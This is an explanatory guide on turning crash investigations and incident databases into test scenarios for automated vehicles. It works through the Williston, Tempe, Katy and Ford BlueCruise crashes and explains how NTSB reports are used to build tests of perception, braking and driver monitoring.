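# Finding test scenarios for automated vehicles in crash investigations and incident databases

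## How crashes become tests, and who investigates them

In an automated vehicle, software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The developer tests that software in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. Each test puts the vehicle into a traffic situation and compares what it does with what it should do. Crash investigations and incident databases are one source of these situations.

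Developers need a source like this because they can write tests only for situations that somebody has thought of, and finding the rest by driving around takes too long. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, wrote that accumulating test kilometres had been good enough for driver assistance but was not economically acceptable for higher levels of automation. They proposed scenario-based testing, which means choosing situations deliberately and varying them. In a footnote, they also gave their opinion that nobody can write a complete set of requirements for a highly automated vehicle. Developers still have to find situations to test, and crashes at least supply ones that are known to happen.

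Not every crash surprises the engineers. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph ran under the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its path, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, a set of Tesla features that includes cruise control and lane keeping. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the car's records held no sign that it had detected the truck. Neither the driver nor the car braked, although the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

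Regulators knew before the Williston crash that crossing traffic was a problem. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began developing tests for automatic braking by deriving scenarios from crash reports. The project identified eight types of crash between vehicles but could not validate tests for two of them, the straight crossing path and the left turn across the path. The NTSB noted that these two most closely resemble the Williston crash, which combined the known problem with a driver who had stopped paying attention and a road for which Tesla had not intended the system.

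### Who is driving, and where

What a test has to reproduce depends on whether a person or the vehicle was supposed to be driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into levels of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. The Autopilot system in the Williston crash was Level 2. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within set conditions. The robotaxi company Waymo describes its vehicles as Level 4, which means that if something fails, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop without relying on a human to take over.

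An ADS would have had to handle the turning truck without a driver's help. A Level 2 system relies on a driver to supervise it, so a test has to cover both the software and the driver. The Williston records show how little a driver can do while the system keeps running. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed its first-level warning seven times, and each time the driver did enough to keep it running. The NTSB concluded that turning force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A simulation that contained only the car's software and the truck would omit how the driver and the system interacted.

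The "set conditions" in which a system is designed to work, including roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer can state the ODD in the owner's manual, or it can program the system not to switch on outside it. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves only by ramps. The road at Williston had junctions and private driveways, but Tesla's software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have let the car cruise there at up to 90 mph.

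A tester therefore has to ask early on whether a crash happened inside the ODD. If it did, the test is whether the vehicle can handle that situation. If it did not, the more pressing test is whether the system refuses to operate there. Williston is mainly a crash of the second kind. In its report, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems add safeguards that confine the systems to the conditions they were designed for.

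### From one crash to many tests

Engineers describe a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, at three levels of detail, which Menzel and colleagues named functional, logical and concrete. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Grade | What it contains | The van example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | The situation in words | A car drives along a street. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into its lane. |
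| Logical scenario | A range for each parameter | Car's speed 15 to 35 mph; pedestrian's speed 0.5 to 3 metres per second; distance between them when the pedestrian comes into view 10 to 40 metres; van's height 1.9 to 2.8 metres |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | 30 mph; 1.5 metres per second; 20 metres; 2.5 metres |

A functional scenario should use an agreed vocabulary, because each term has to be turned into parameters in the logical scenario. A logical scenario can also include probabilities, so that common speeds come up more often than rare ones, and conditions that link one parameter to another. In this example, the van must be taller than the pedestrian to hide them from view.

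The ranges matter because a small change in speed can determine whether the car hits the pedestrian. A car at speed *v* that takes time *t* to start braking and then slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If *t* is half a second and *a* is 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car at 30 mph stops in about 19.5 metres, just short of the pedestrian 20 metres away. At 35 mph it needs about 25 metres and would reach the pedestrian still doing about 19 mph. Both runs belong to the same logical scenario, so a developer who tested only the first would record a success and miss the collision.

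Nobody can test every concrete scenario, because continuous ranges contain infinitely many. Even ten values for each of the four parameters above would make 10,000 scenarios. Menzel and colleagues noted established methods for choosing representative values, such as testing at the edges of each range, but said that these methods did not establish how much testing provides meaningful coverage (the share of relevant situations that a set of tests contains).

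A concrete scenario still needs pass and fail criteria to become a test case, according to the definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from an international standard. One possible criterion is that the car does not touch the pedestrian, but that may be the wrong one if no driver, human or automated, could have stopped in the distance available.

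The three grades are also used outside research. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used logical scenarios, derived from a United Nations regulation, to specify tests for an automated lane-keeping system. The paper also notes that "concrete" is ambiguous, since it can mean fixing a value for each attribute or fixing the whole path that every road user takes. The difference matters when the software under test behaves differently from the vehicle that crashed, because a pedestrian on a fixed path will keep walking when a real one might stop.

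Menzel and colleagues wrote for developers who start with an idea in words and turn it into a test with numbers. A crash is already a concrete event. Williston, for example, involved one speed, one gradient and one truck of known length. To make more than one test from it, an analyst first has to decide which words describe the event and which of its values could easily have been different, then choose new values for further concrete cases. The choice of words depends heavily on who wrote the account of the crash and what they wanted to find out.

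### Who looks into a crash

At Williston the police investigated whether anyone had committed an offence, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield. Its officers reached the scene first, so later investigators relied on their photographs, the blood sample they took and their interview with a witness. The NTSB learned the circumstances only when NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 June, more than seven weeks after the crash. By the time the NTSB began its own investigation, the truck's tractor unit was back in service. Some of its engine data for the time of the collision was no longer available because somebody had moved the tractor unit the day after the crash.

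NHTSA investigates whether a vehicle has a safety defect and oversees any recall. It closed its Williston inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect in Autopilot or the automatic braking. In NHTSA's track tests, the Tesla's automatic braking avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes tested alongside it responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the companies NHTSA contacted said it had designed its braking for such cases in vehicles up to the 2016 model year. Finding that a system worked as designed, but was not designed for the crash that occurred, can be as useful for choosing test scenarios as finding a defect.

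NHTSA's inquiries start in several ways. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system. Such reports prompted *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), an inquiry into Avride vehicles that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid objects in the road. News coverage prompted another inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency can also return to a recall to examine whether the remedy worked. It was doing so with Waymo in November 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Because news coverage can prompt an inquiry, the list of inquiries is a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens.

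The company investigates to decide what to change in its own product, and it usually holds the best evidence. Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables from the car, which investigators could retrieve and interpret only with Tesla's help and its proprietary software. Tesla was also the quickest to act, sending new software to its whole fleet in September 2016, four months before NHTSA closed its inquiry and almost a year before the NTSB finished. Drivers at speeds above 45 mph now got a warning after two or three minutes with their hands off the wheel, instead of up to five, and three warnings shut Autosteer off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The NTSB observed that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

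The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident, which it states formally without assigning legal liability. US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. At Williston, it named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long. The point about design went beyond both the traffic citation and NHTSA's finding, and it suggests also testing how long a driver can ignore the road before the system responds.

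The NTSB cannot force anyone to act on its findings, but Lung and Carlson, in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, say that transport companies typically adopt its recommendations. NHTSA's record on driving automation is less encouraging. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed as open a recommendation from the Williston report that NHTSA develop a way to verify the safeguards on Level 2 systems. It also rated NHTSA's response to several later recommendations on ADS testing as unacceptable.

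Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors, who would investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to reduce future risk, without deciding blame. In 2025 the British government said it aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

### Ten years of investigations

According to the NTSB, Williston was the first fatal crash involving a vehicle with driving automation engaged. The agency's first cases involving an ADS followed soon after. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists a low-speed shuttle that crashed in Las Vegas in November 2017, on its first day of testing with passengers, and a test vehicle that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB also continued to investigate crashes involving partial automation. After another fatal Tesla crash, in Mountain View, California, in 2018, it again listed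 the operational design domain among the safety issues. In March 2026 it reported on two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, in which neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact.

The two newest cases date from January 2026 and involve Waymo vehicles with nobody at the wheel. One passed a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas, and another struck a child crossing the road in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB still described both investigations as open in early September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months; the Williston report took 16. Tests built from these events before 2027 will probably have to rely on preliminary facts.

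### The work in order

Whichever body wrote the account, the route from a crash to a working test has much the same steps.

1. Read the investigation and set down in sequence what the vehicle detected, what it did and what the people involved did.
2. Compare the crash with others to see whether they share a weakness.
3. Choose an incident database and check its records for duplicates, gaps and mistakes.
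4. Search the records for patterns and for edge cases, which are rare situations or rare combinations of ordinary conditions.
5. Rebuild the crash in simulation as a concrete scenario and compare the result with the physical evidence.
6. Widen it into a logical scenario and draw new concrete scenarios from the ranges.
7. Decide what counts as a pass, run the tests, and keep the failures as regression tests to rerun on every new version of the software.
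8. After the developer has changed the software, watch the vehicles in service to find out whether the failure has stopped.

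## Reading an investigation report: the Tempe crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and a developmental ADS. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. Most of what a tester can learn from the crash comes from two NTSB documents: the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a 16-page technical report, *Vehicle Automation Report*.

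### How an investigation proceeds

The NTSB heard about the crash the next day and sent a team of specialists to investigate the road, the vehicle, the company's operations, human performance and the onboard recorders. Uber's group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation became parties to the investigation. A party is an organisation whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and whose technical knowledge the investigators need. The NTSB decides whom to invite and describes participation as a privilege that confers no rights. In *The Party System*, it adds that people in legal or litigation posts may not serve.

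An NTSB investigator chairs each specialist group and writes its factual report. The parties check the report for accuracy, and the NTSB then places it in the public docket, the open file on the case. The automation group at Tempe consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's group and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. As with Tesla at Williston, a company under investigation therefore supplied much of the evidence. The investigators compared Uber's record of the car's movements with data from the Volvo's own control modules and found that the two agreed. They could not check in this way how the ADS had classified the pedestrian, because only Uber's system recorded that.

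The NTSB issues a preliminary report about a month after an accident. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, it contains only facts collected on scene, without analysis or a probable cause. The agency may also hold a hearing where witnesses testify under oath, and it usually adds the transcript to the docket. The staff then analyse the facts and draft the final report. Either an office director approves the draft or the Board adopts it at a public meeting, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The parties take no part in the analysis, but they can submit proposed findings and recommendations for the docket. When a case goes to the Board, its members vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft, as the NTSB (2024) explains in guidance for aviation accidents. The Board adopted the Tempe report on 19 November 2019, 20 months after the crash.

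### The documents a tester needs

The probable cause statement for the Tempe crash is of little use for testing software because it does not cover how the software tracked the pedestrian. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails) as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian, who had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

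The recommendations are no better as a source of scenarios. The NTSB issued six. It asked NHTSA to require and evaluate safety self-assessments from companies that test on public roads, Arizona to review applications for testing, an association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. None specifies a change to the driving software, which Uber had already changed by the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018.

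A test engineer should therefore start with the factual chapters, especially section 1.5 of the final report, and then go to the docket. The docket often holds more information because the final report must explain a cause and support recommendations, and is therefore selective. The Tempe report repeatedly refers readers to the docket for detail on the street lighting, the camera recordings, Uber's operations and the Volvo's data modules.

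The NTSB's technical report from the docket also has facts that the final report omits. It says that Uber had planned some of its changes to the system before the crash, so not every later improvement was a response to it. It also says that Uber tested its new software on the sensor data recorded that night, whereas the final report says only that the company simulated the circumstances of the crash. The final report, in turn, gives speeds to a tenth of a mile per hour. It is worth reading both reports and trusting the tables over the text. The text of the technical report says that the system first classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, but the table two pages earlier lists her first classification as a vehicle.

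### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's ADS operated only on routes the company had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph and in any lighting. The crash happened on one of those routes and within the ODD, so the system should have been able to handle the situation.

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It used the class to assign the object a goal, such as following a traffic lane, and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict its path. In the table, "static" means the system predicted the object would stay where it was.

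| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
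| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around the object to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering around is no longer possible; system determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
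| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the wheel, which switches the ADS off |
| 0 | 39 | | | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | | Operator brakes |

The car slowed from about 45 to 40 mph because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The system had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. A reader looking at the speeds could mistake the slowdown for braking for the pedestrian.

### Why the system did not stop

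The radar detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres ahead, which left ample room to stop, but the system did not correctly predict her path. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history. Without that history it could not measure her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was, out of the car's way. If the class then held for another reading, the system had a short history and a goal to use, and it predicted that she, as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", would travel along the left lane with the traffic, which was also out of the car's way.

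Her actual movement was steady enough to extrapolate. At 5.6 seconds before impact she was in the middle of the turn lanes, and by 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane. Based on the lane widths, she moved about 3 metres sideways in those 1.7 seconds, or 1.8 metres per second. If the system had kept her earlier positions when it reclassified her, it could have predicted her path into the car's lane several seconds before impact.

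Classifying the woman correctly would have only partly helped. Uber's software assigned an explicit goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman at Tempe as a pedestrian, so it had neither a goal nor a movement history from which to predict her crossing.

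The braking rules took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a rate engineers call jerk). In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. It did not alert her when that second began. After the delay, the system braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

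Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. Like the delay, the rule against braking hard only to soften an impact relied on the operator to avoid a collision or reduce its severity. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, because together they removed protection that the car could have provided.

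If the software had braked without the delay but kept its other braking limits, the car would still have struck her at over 30 mph. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Under the software's jerk limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the full 7 metres per second squared, which is longer than the time left. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. By the same calculation, the impact speed with that limit would have been about 23 mph.

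### From layers of cause to tests

A developer who knew only the outline of the crash might write the functional scenario "pedestrian crosses at night". Uber's software could well have passed that test the day before the crash. If the pedestrian were a dummy without a bicycle and the system classified it correctly throughout, the system would keep its tracking history, predict a crossing path and slow the car gently with seconds to spare. The run would never reach the emergency braking rules, and it would not test the Volvo's own safety systems or the person in the driver's seat.

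Darkness may not be the most important condition, because radar and lidar do not depend on daylight and both detected the woman more than 5 seconds before impact. But the forward camera's recording shows her only for about the last 2 seconds, so poor light may have made her harder to classify. Running the same scenario by day and by night would show how much darkness mattered.

The NTSB gave two explanations for the system's failure to classify the pedestrian correctly. In its factual chapter, it wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. In its analysis, it treated the failure to identify her as separate from the failure to assign her a goal, and called identification a challenging task for any automated driving system. Four test runs would help to distinguish these explanations: a pedestrian with and without a bicycle,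 each on and off a crosswalk. If the classification changes with the location, the developer should check how the software uses the map, and if it changes with the bicycle, how the software recognises shapes. In each run, the tester should record every change of classification as well as whether the car stopped, because a car with an unstable classification can stop in time at one speed and fail to at a slightly higher one.

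**Prediction.** A better classifier would hide the tracking fault without removing it. A developer can test prediction separately by feeding the software a simulated object that crosses the road at a steady pace while its class changes every few tenths of a second. The predicted path should continue across the road. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block.

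The company could have found the missing scenario in its own training course. Uber taught its operators to watch for jaywalkers and had them practise with motorised dummies on a closed track. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the ADS was driving. The company's crash history would have been less useful, because none of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved an Uber car striking a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. The fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times.

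To test the **braking logic**, the hazard has to appear late. A tester could reveal an obstacle at 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 seconds before impact and measure the car's impact speed, since recording only "collision" would not distinguish a crash at 39 mph from one at 15 mph. Rerunning the Tempe crash would not test this logic. Uber reran it with its September 2018 software and reported that the system classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. If that is right, the system never used its new braking rules because its perception had improved.

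Any change that makes a car brake more readily also needs to be tested in runs with no real hazard, to count how often the car brakes unnecessarily. Uber said that false alarms had not increased after it removed the one-second delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is little evidence of how a fleet would behave at 45 mph.

The Volvo XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

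Volvo simulated what its systems would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and its results fit poorly with the limits Volvo stated for the system. The pedestrian function worked up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated braking began, and it could reduce the speed by at most 28 mph, which would have left the car travelling at about 15 mph. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provides better evidence. Thatcham ran the same model of car at the Tempe speed towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

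Tests of this layer check the car's configuration. The tester lists which safety systems are active in each driving mode, then runs the same crossing with the ADS alone, with the factory systems alone and with both. The runs with both must include a case in which they command the brakes at the same time. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority. A regression test should cover both changes.

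The car's inward-facing camera showed the supervising operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked up about 1 second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

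One test for this layer measures whether the alert comes early enough for someone to act on it. At Tempe it sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late. Another test measures how well people supervise after long periods in which nothing goes wrong. Research reviewed by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A track trial with a staged hazard every few minutes would keep participants alert and so overstate how well people supervise. The hazard should come once, unannounced, after a long uneventful drive.

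Driving scenarios cannot show how well a company oversees its operators, such as whether it notices that they use their phones. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash.

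An auditor can test oversight by picking shifts at random, counting the violations on video and comparing that count with the number the company caught. The company can also run a drill on a closed course, in which an operator looks away on purpose and a colleague times how long someone takes to intervene. Such a drill would suit the camera system that Uber installed after the crash, which sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor after several seconds of inattention.

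Staffing changes call for retesting as much as software changes do. In autumn 2017 Uber went from two operators per car to one, after a new tablet simplified the second operator's job of logging events. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of protection. Before putting more cars on the road, Uber could have measured the loss by repeating the supervision trial with one person in the car.

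### Tests built on early accounts

Tests based on what was known in the first week after the Tempe crash would have been misleading, though a developer may not want to wait 20 months for a final report. The dash-camera video made the road look much darker than investigators found it at the same hour, and in a police trial the driver could see a stand-in pedestrian from 194 metres away. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. A developer relying on the video and the operator's account would probably have tested an unlit road and a distracting tablet, and neither test would have reproduced the crash.

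The same problem arose on the evening of 19 June 2026, when a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). Local authorities at first also said that driver assistance had been engaged, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The victim's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the technology had failed to detect the end of the road (Transport Topics, 2026). Based on these accounts, the test would put the system in control on a street that ends at a T-junction, and the car would pass if it stopped or turned.

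Tesla's head of AI gave a different account within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had reached 73 mph. Tesla had an interest in that account, but the recorded data supported it. The NTSB confirmed in its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on 15 July, that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

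Small differences in wording lead to different tests. Transport Topics paraphrased Tesla as saying that the system "wasn't engaged", which would leave nothing about the automation to test. In the NTSB's account, the system was engaged and then overridden, which suggests a test in which the driver floors the accelerator on a residential street while the system is on. The tester would record what warning the car gives, whether the system keeps steering and whether anything limits the speed as the car approaches the junction.

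The preliminary report does not establish the cause either. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* summarised the NTSB as saying that the driver, not the software, had caused the crash. The NTSB had reported only what the pedal and speed data showed, and was still working to determine the probable cause. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash in the Houston area, near Spring in 2021, the NTSB (2021) had warned against drawing conclusions about cause from a preliminary report. Pedal data alone cannot show why a driver pressed the pedal, and a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake may need a different safeguard from one who meant to speed up.

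A developer can still write both the T-junction test and the accelerator test now, since a Level 2 car could encounter either situation. For each test, the developer should record which account it comes from and which values are measured and which are claimed, so that somebody can correct the test when the NTSB opens the docket.

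## Comparing crashes to find a shared weakness: cars stopped in the lane

An investigation of one crash often leaves several possible explanations because all the conditions were present together. A second crash in different conditions can rule out some of those explanations. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes that can be compared this way. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at highway speed while using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. The crashes happened eight days apart and killed three people in total.

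| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph in a work zone, normally 55 |
| Light | Dark, with street lighting | Dark, with little direct light at the crash site |
| Clear view of the stopped car | About 400 metres, on a straight road | At least 160 metres, on a curve over a crest |
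| Stationary vehicle | Honda CR-V in the centre lane | Hyundai Elantra in the left lane, behind a Toyota Prius |
| Vehicle ahead that swerved away | Chevrolet Cruze | Hyundai Genesis |
| Braking or evasive steering | None by driver or system | None by driver or system |
| Ford driver | No signs of intoxication; looking mostly at the infotainment screen | Estimated blood alcohol of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL (legal standard 0.08); cannabis in blood; probably using a phone |
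| Record from the forward sensors | None saved | Stationary vehicle detected 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Forward camera images | None saved | Elantra visible 1 second before impact |
| Driver monitor's verdict | Attentive | Attentive |

### What the two crashes share

Comparing the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes shows that the failure to brake does not depend on alcohol, roadworks or heavy speeding. The Philadelphia driver was going 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and a developer who read only that report could reasonably blame the alcohol, the speeding or the phone. San Antonio had no work zone, and its driver showed no signs of intoxication and was less than 5 mph over the limit. The car still did not brake, although the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds on a lit road.

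In the San Antonio crash, the module that records what the forward sensors detect saved nothing, so the NTSB could not tell whether the car had missed the Honda or had detected it and then rejected the detection. The same type of module did save data in the Philadelphia crash. The combined radar and camera signal registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking needs a confidence of 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to act on it. The San Antonio car may have failed in another way, but the Philadelphia data are a good reason for testers to record the sensors' confidence throughout the approach, as well as whether the car brakes.

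Both crashes involved a stationary vehicle in the lane, a speed above 70 mph, darkness and a driver who was not watching the road. Ford's design partly explains this pattern. BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford designed it so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it did this because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and sudden, needless braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit.

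Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without that limit. However, Ford said it did not expect the current generation of radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark. The NTSB found no mechanical defect in either Ford, and neither had an unrepaired recall or an open defect investigation. As at Williston, the equipment seems to have worked as designed, but it was not designed to handle the conditions of the crash.

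Under Ford's definition of "stationary", the target in a test has to be stopped before it comes within range of the sensors. If the car ahead brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it, they have already registered it as moving, and the 65 mph rule does not apply.

It is less clear that darkness mattered. Both crashes happened at night, but the report has no daytime crash for comparison. Both cars were also the same model with the same version of BlueCruise, so the comparison cannot show whether other makes have the weakness. A tester can separate the effects of speed and darkness by repeating the approach at 60 and 70 mph, by day and by night. Ford's records of times BlueCruise did slow for a stopped car would also help, but crash reports don't include them.

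### Two misleading similarities

Alcohol appears in both reports, but in different roles. In San Antonio, the driver of the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. His drinking may explain why the Honda was there, though the NTSB could not establish the reason, but it has no bearing on why the Ford failed to stop.

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slow or stopped vehicle. The report's summary describes a car swerving out of the way moments before each crash, so a reader could easily conclude that cut-outs are the shared pattern.

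The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio crash was not a cut-out. The driver of the Cruze said she changed lanes and then saw the crash in her mirror, which she variously estimated was 5 to 15 seconds later. Investigators found that the road gave her a clear view behind for at least 11 seconds. The Ford driver did not report seeing any other vehicle. The evidence suggested that the Ford had not been directly behind the Cruze, so the Cruze would not have hidden the Honda from the Ford driver.

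In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis left the Ford's lane, because the module saved only 2 seconds of data from before the impact. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 64 metres from the Elantra, but its system was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and almost 5 metres to the right. That position, in the centre lane just beyond the Elantra, is consistent with the Genesis. Even with no car in the way, the curve and crest would have limited the Ford driver's view of the Elantra to about 5 seconds at her speed, compared with 7.9 seconds at 45 mph.

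A developer should therefore write two scenarios. In the first, the stopped car is visible throughout. In the second, called a cut-out, a lead car hides the stopped car and then moves aside, and the tester varies how late the lead car moves. A developer who ran only the cut-out might conclude that the automated car failed because it had too little time to respond, but the San Antonio car had plenty of time.

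### How the driver monitor missed both drivers

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. It treats the driver as attentive only while they look through the windscreen at the road. It gives an alert when the driver has looked elsewhere for 5 continuous seconds. If the driver still does not look back, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes. The timer resets whenever the system detects the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds.

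In the last 5 seconds at San Antonio, the driver looked at the infotainment screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. No glance away came near the 5-second limit, and the monitor rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. He had watched the road for one second in total. (The report's factual chapter puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the listed glances add up to 5 seconds only with the higher figure.)

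Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without getting an alert. The driver would watch the road 4 percent of the time, and at the San Antonio speed the car would travel about 160 metres between glances.

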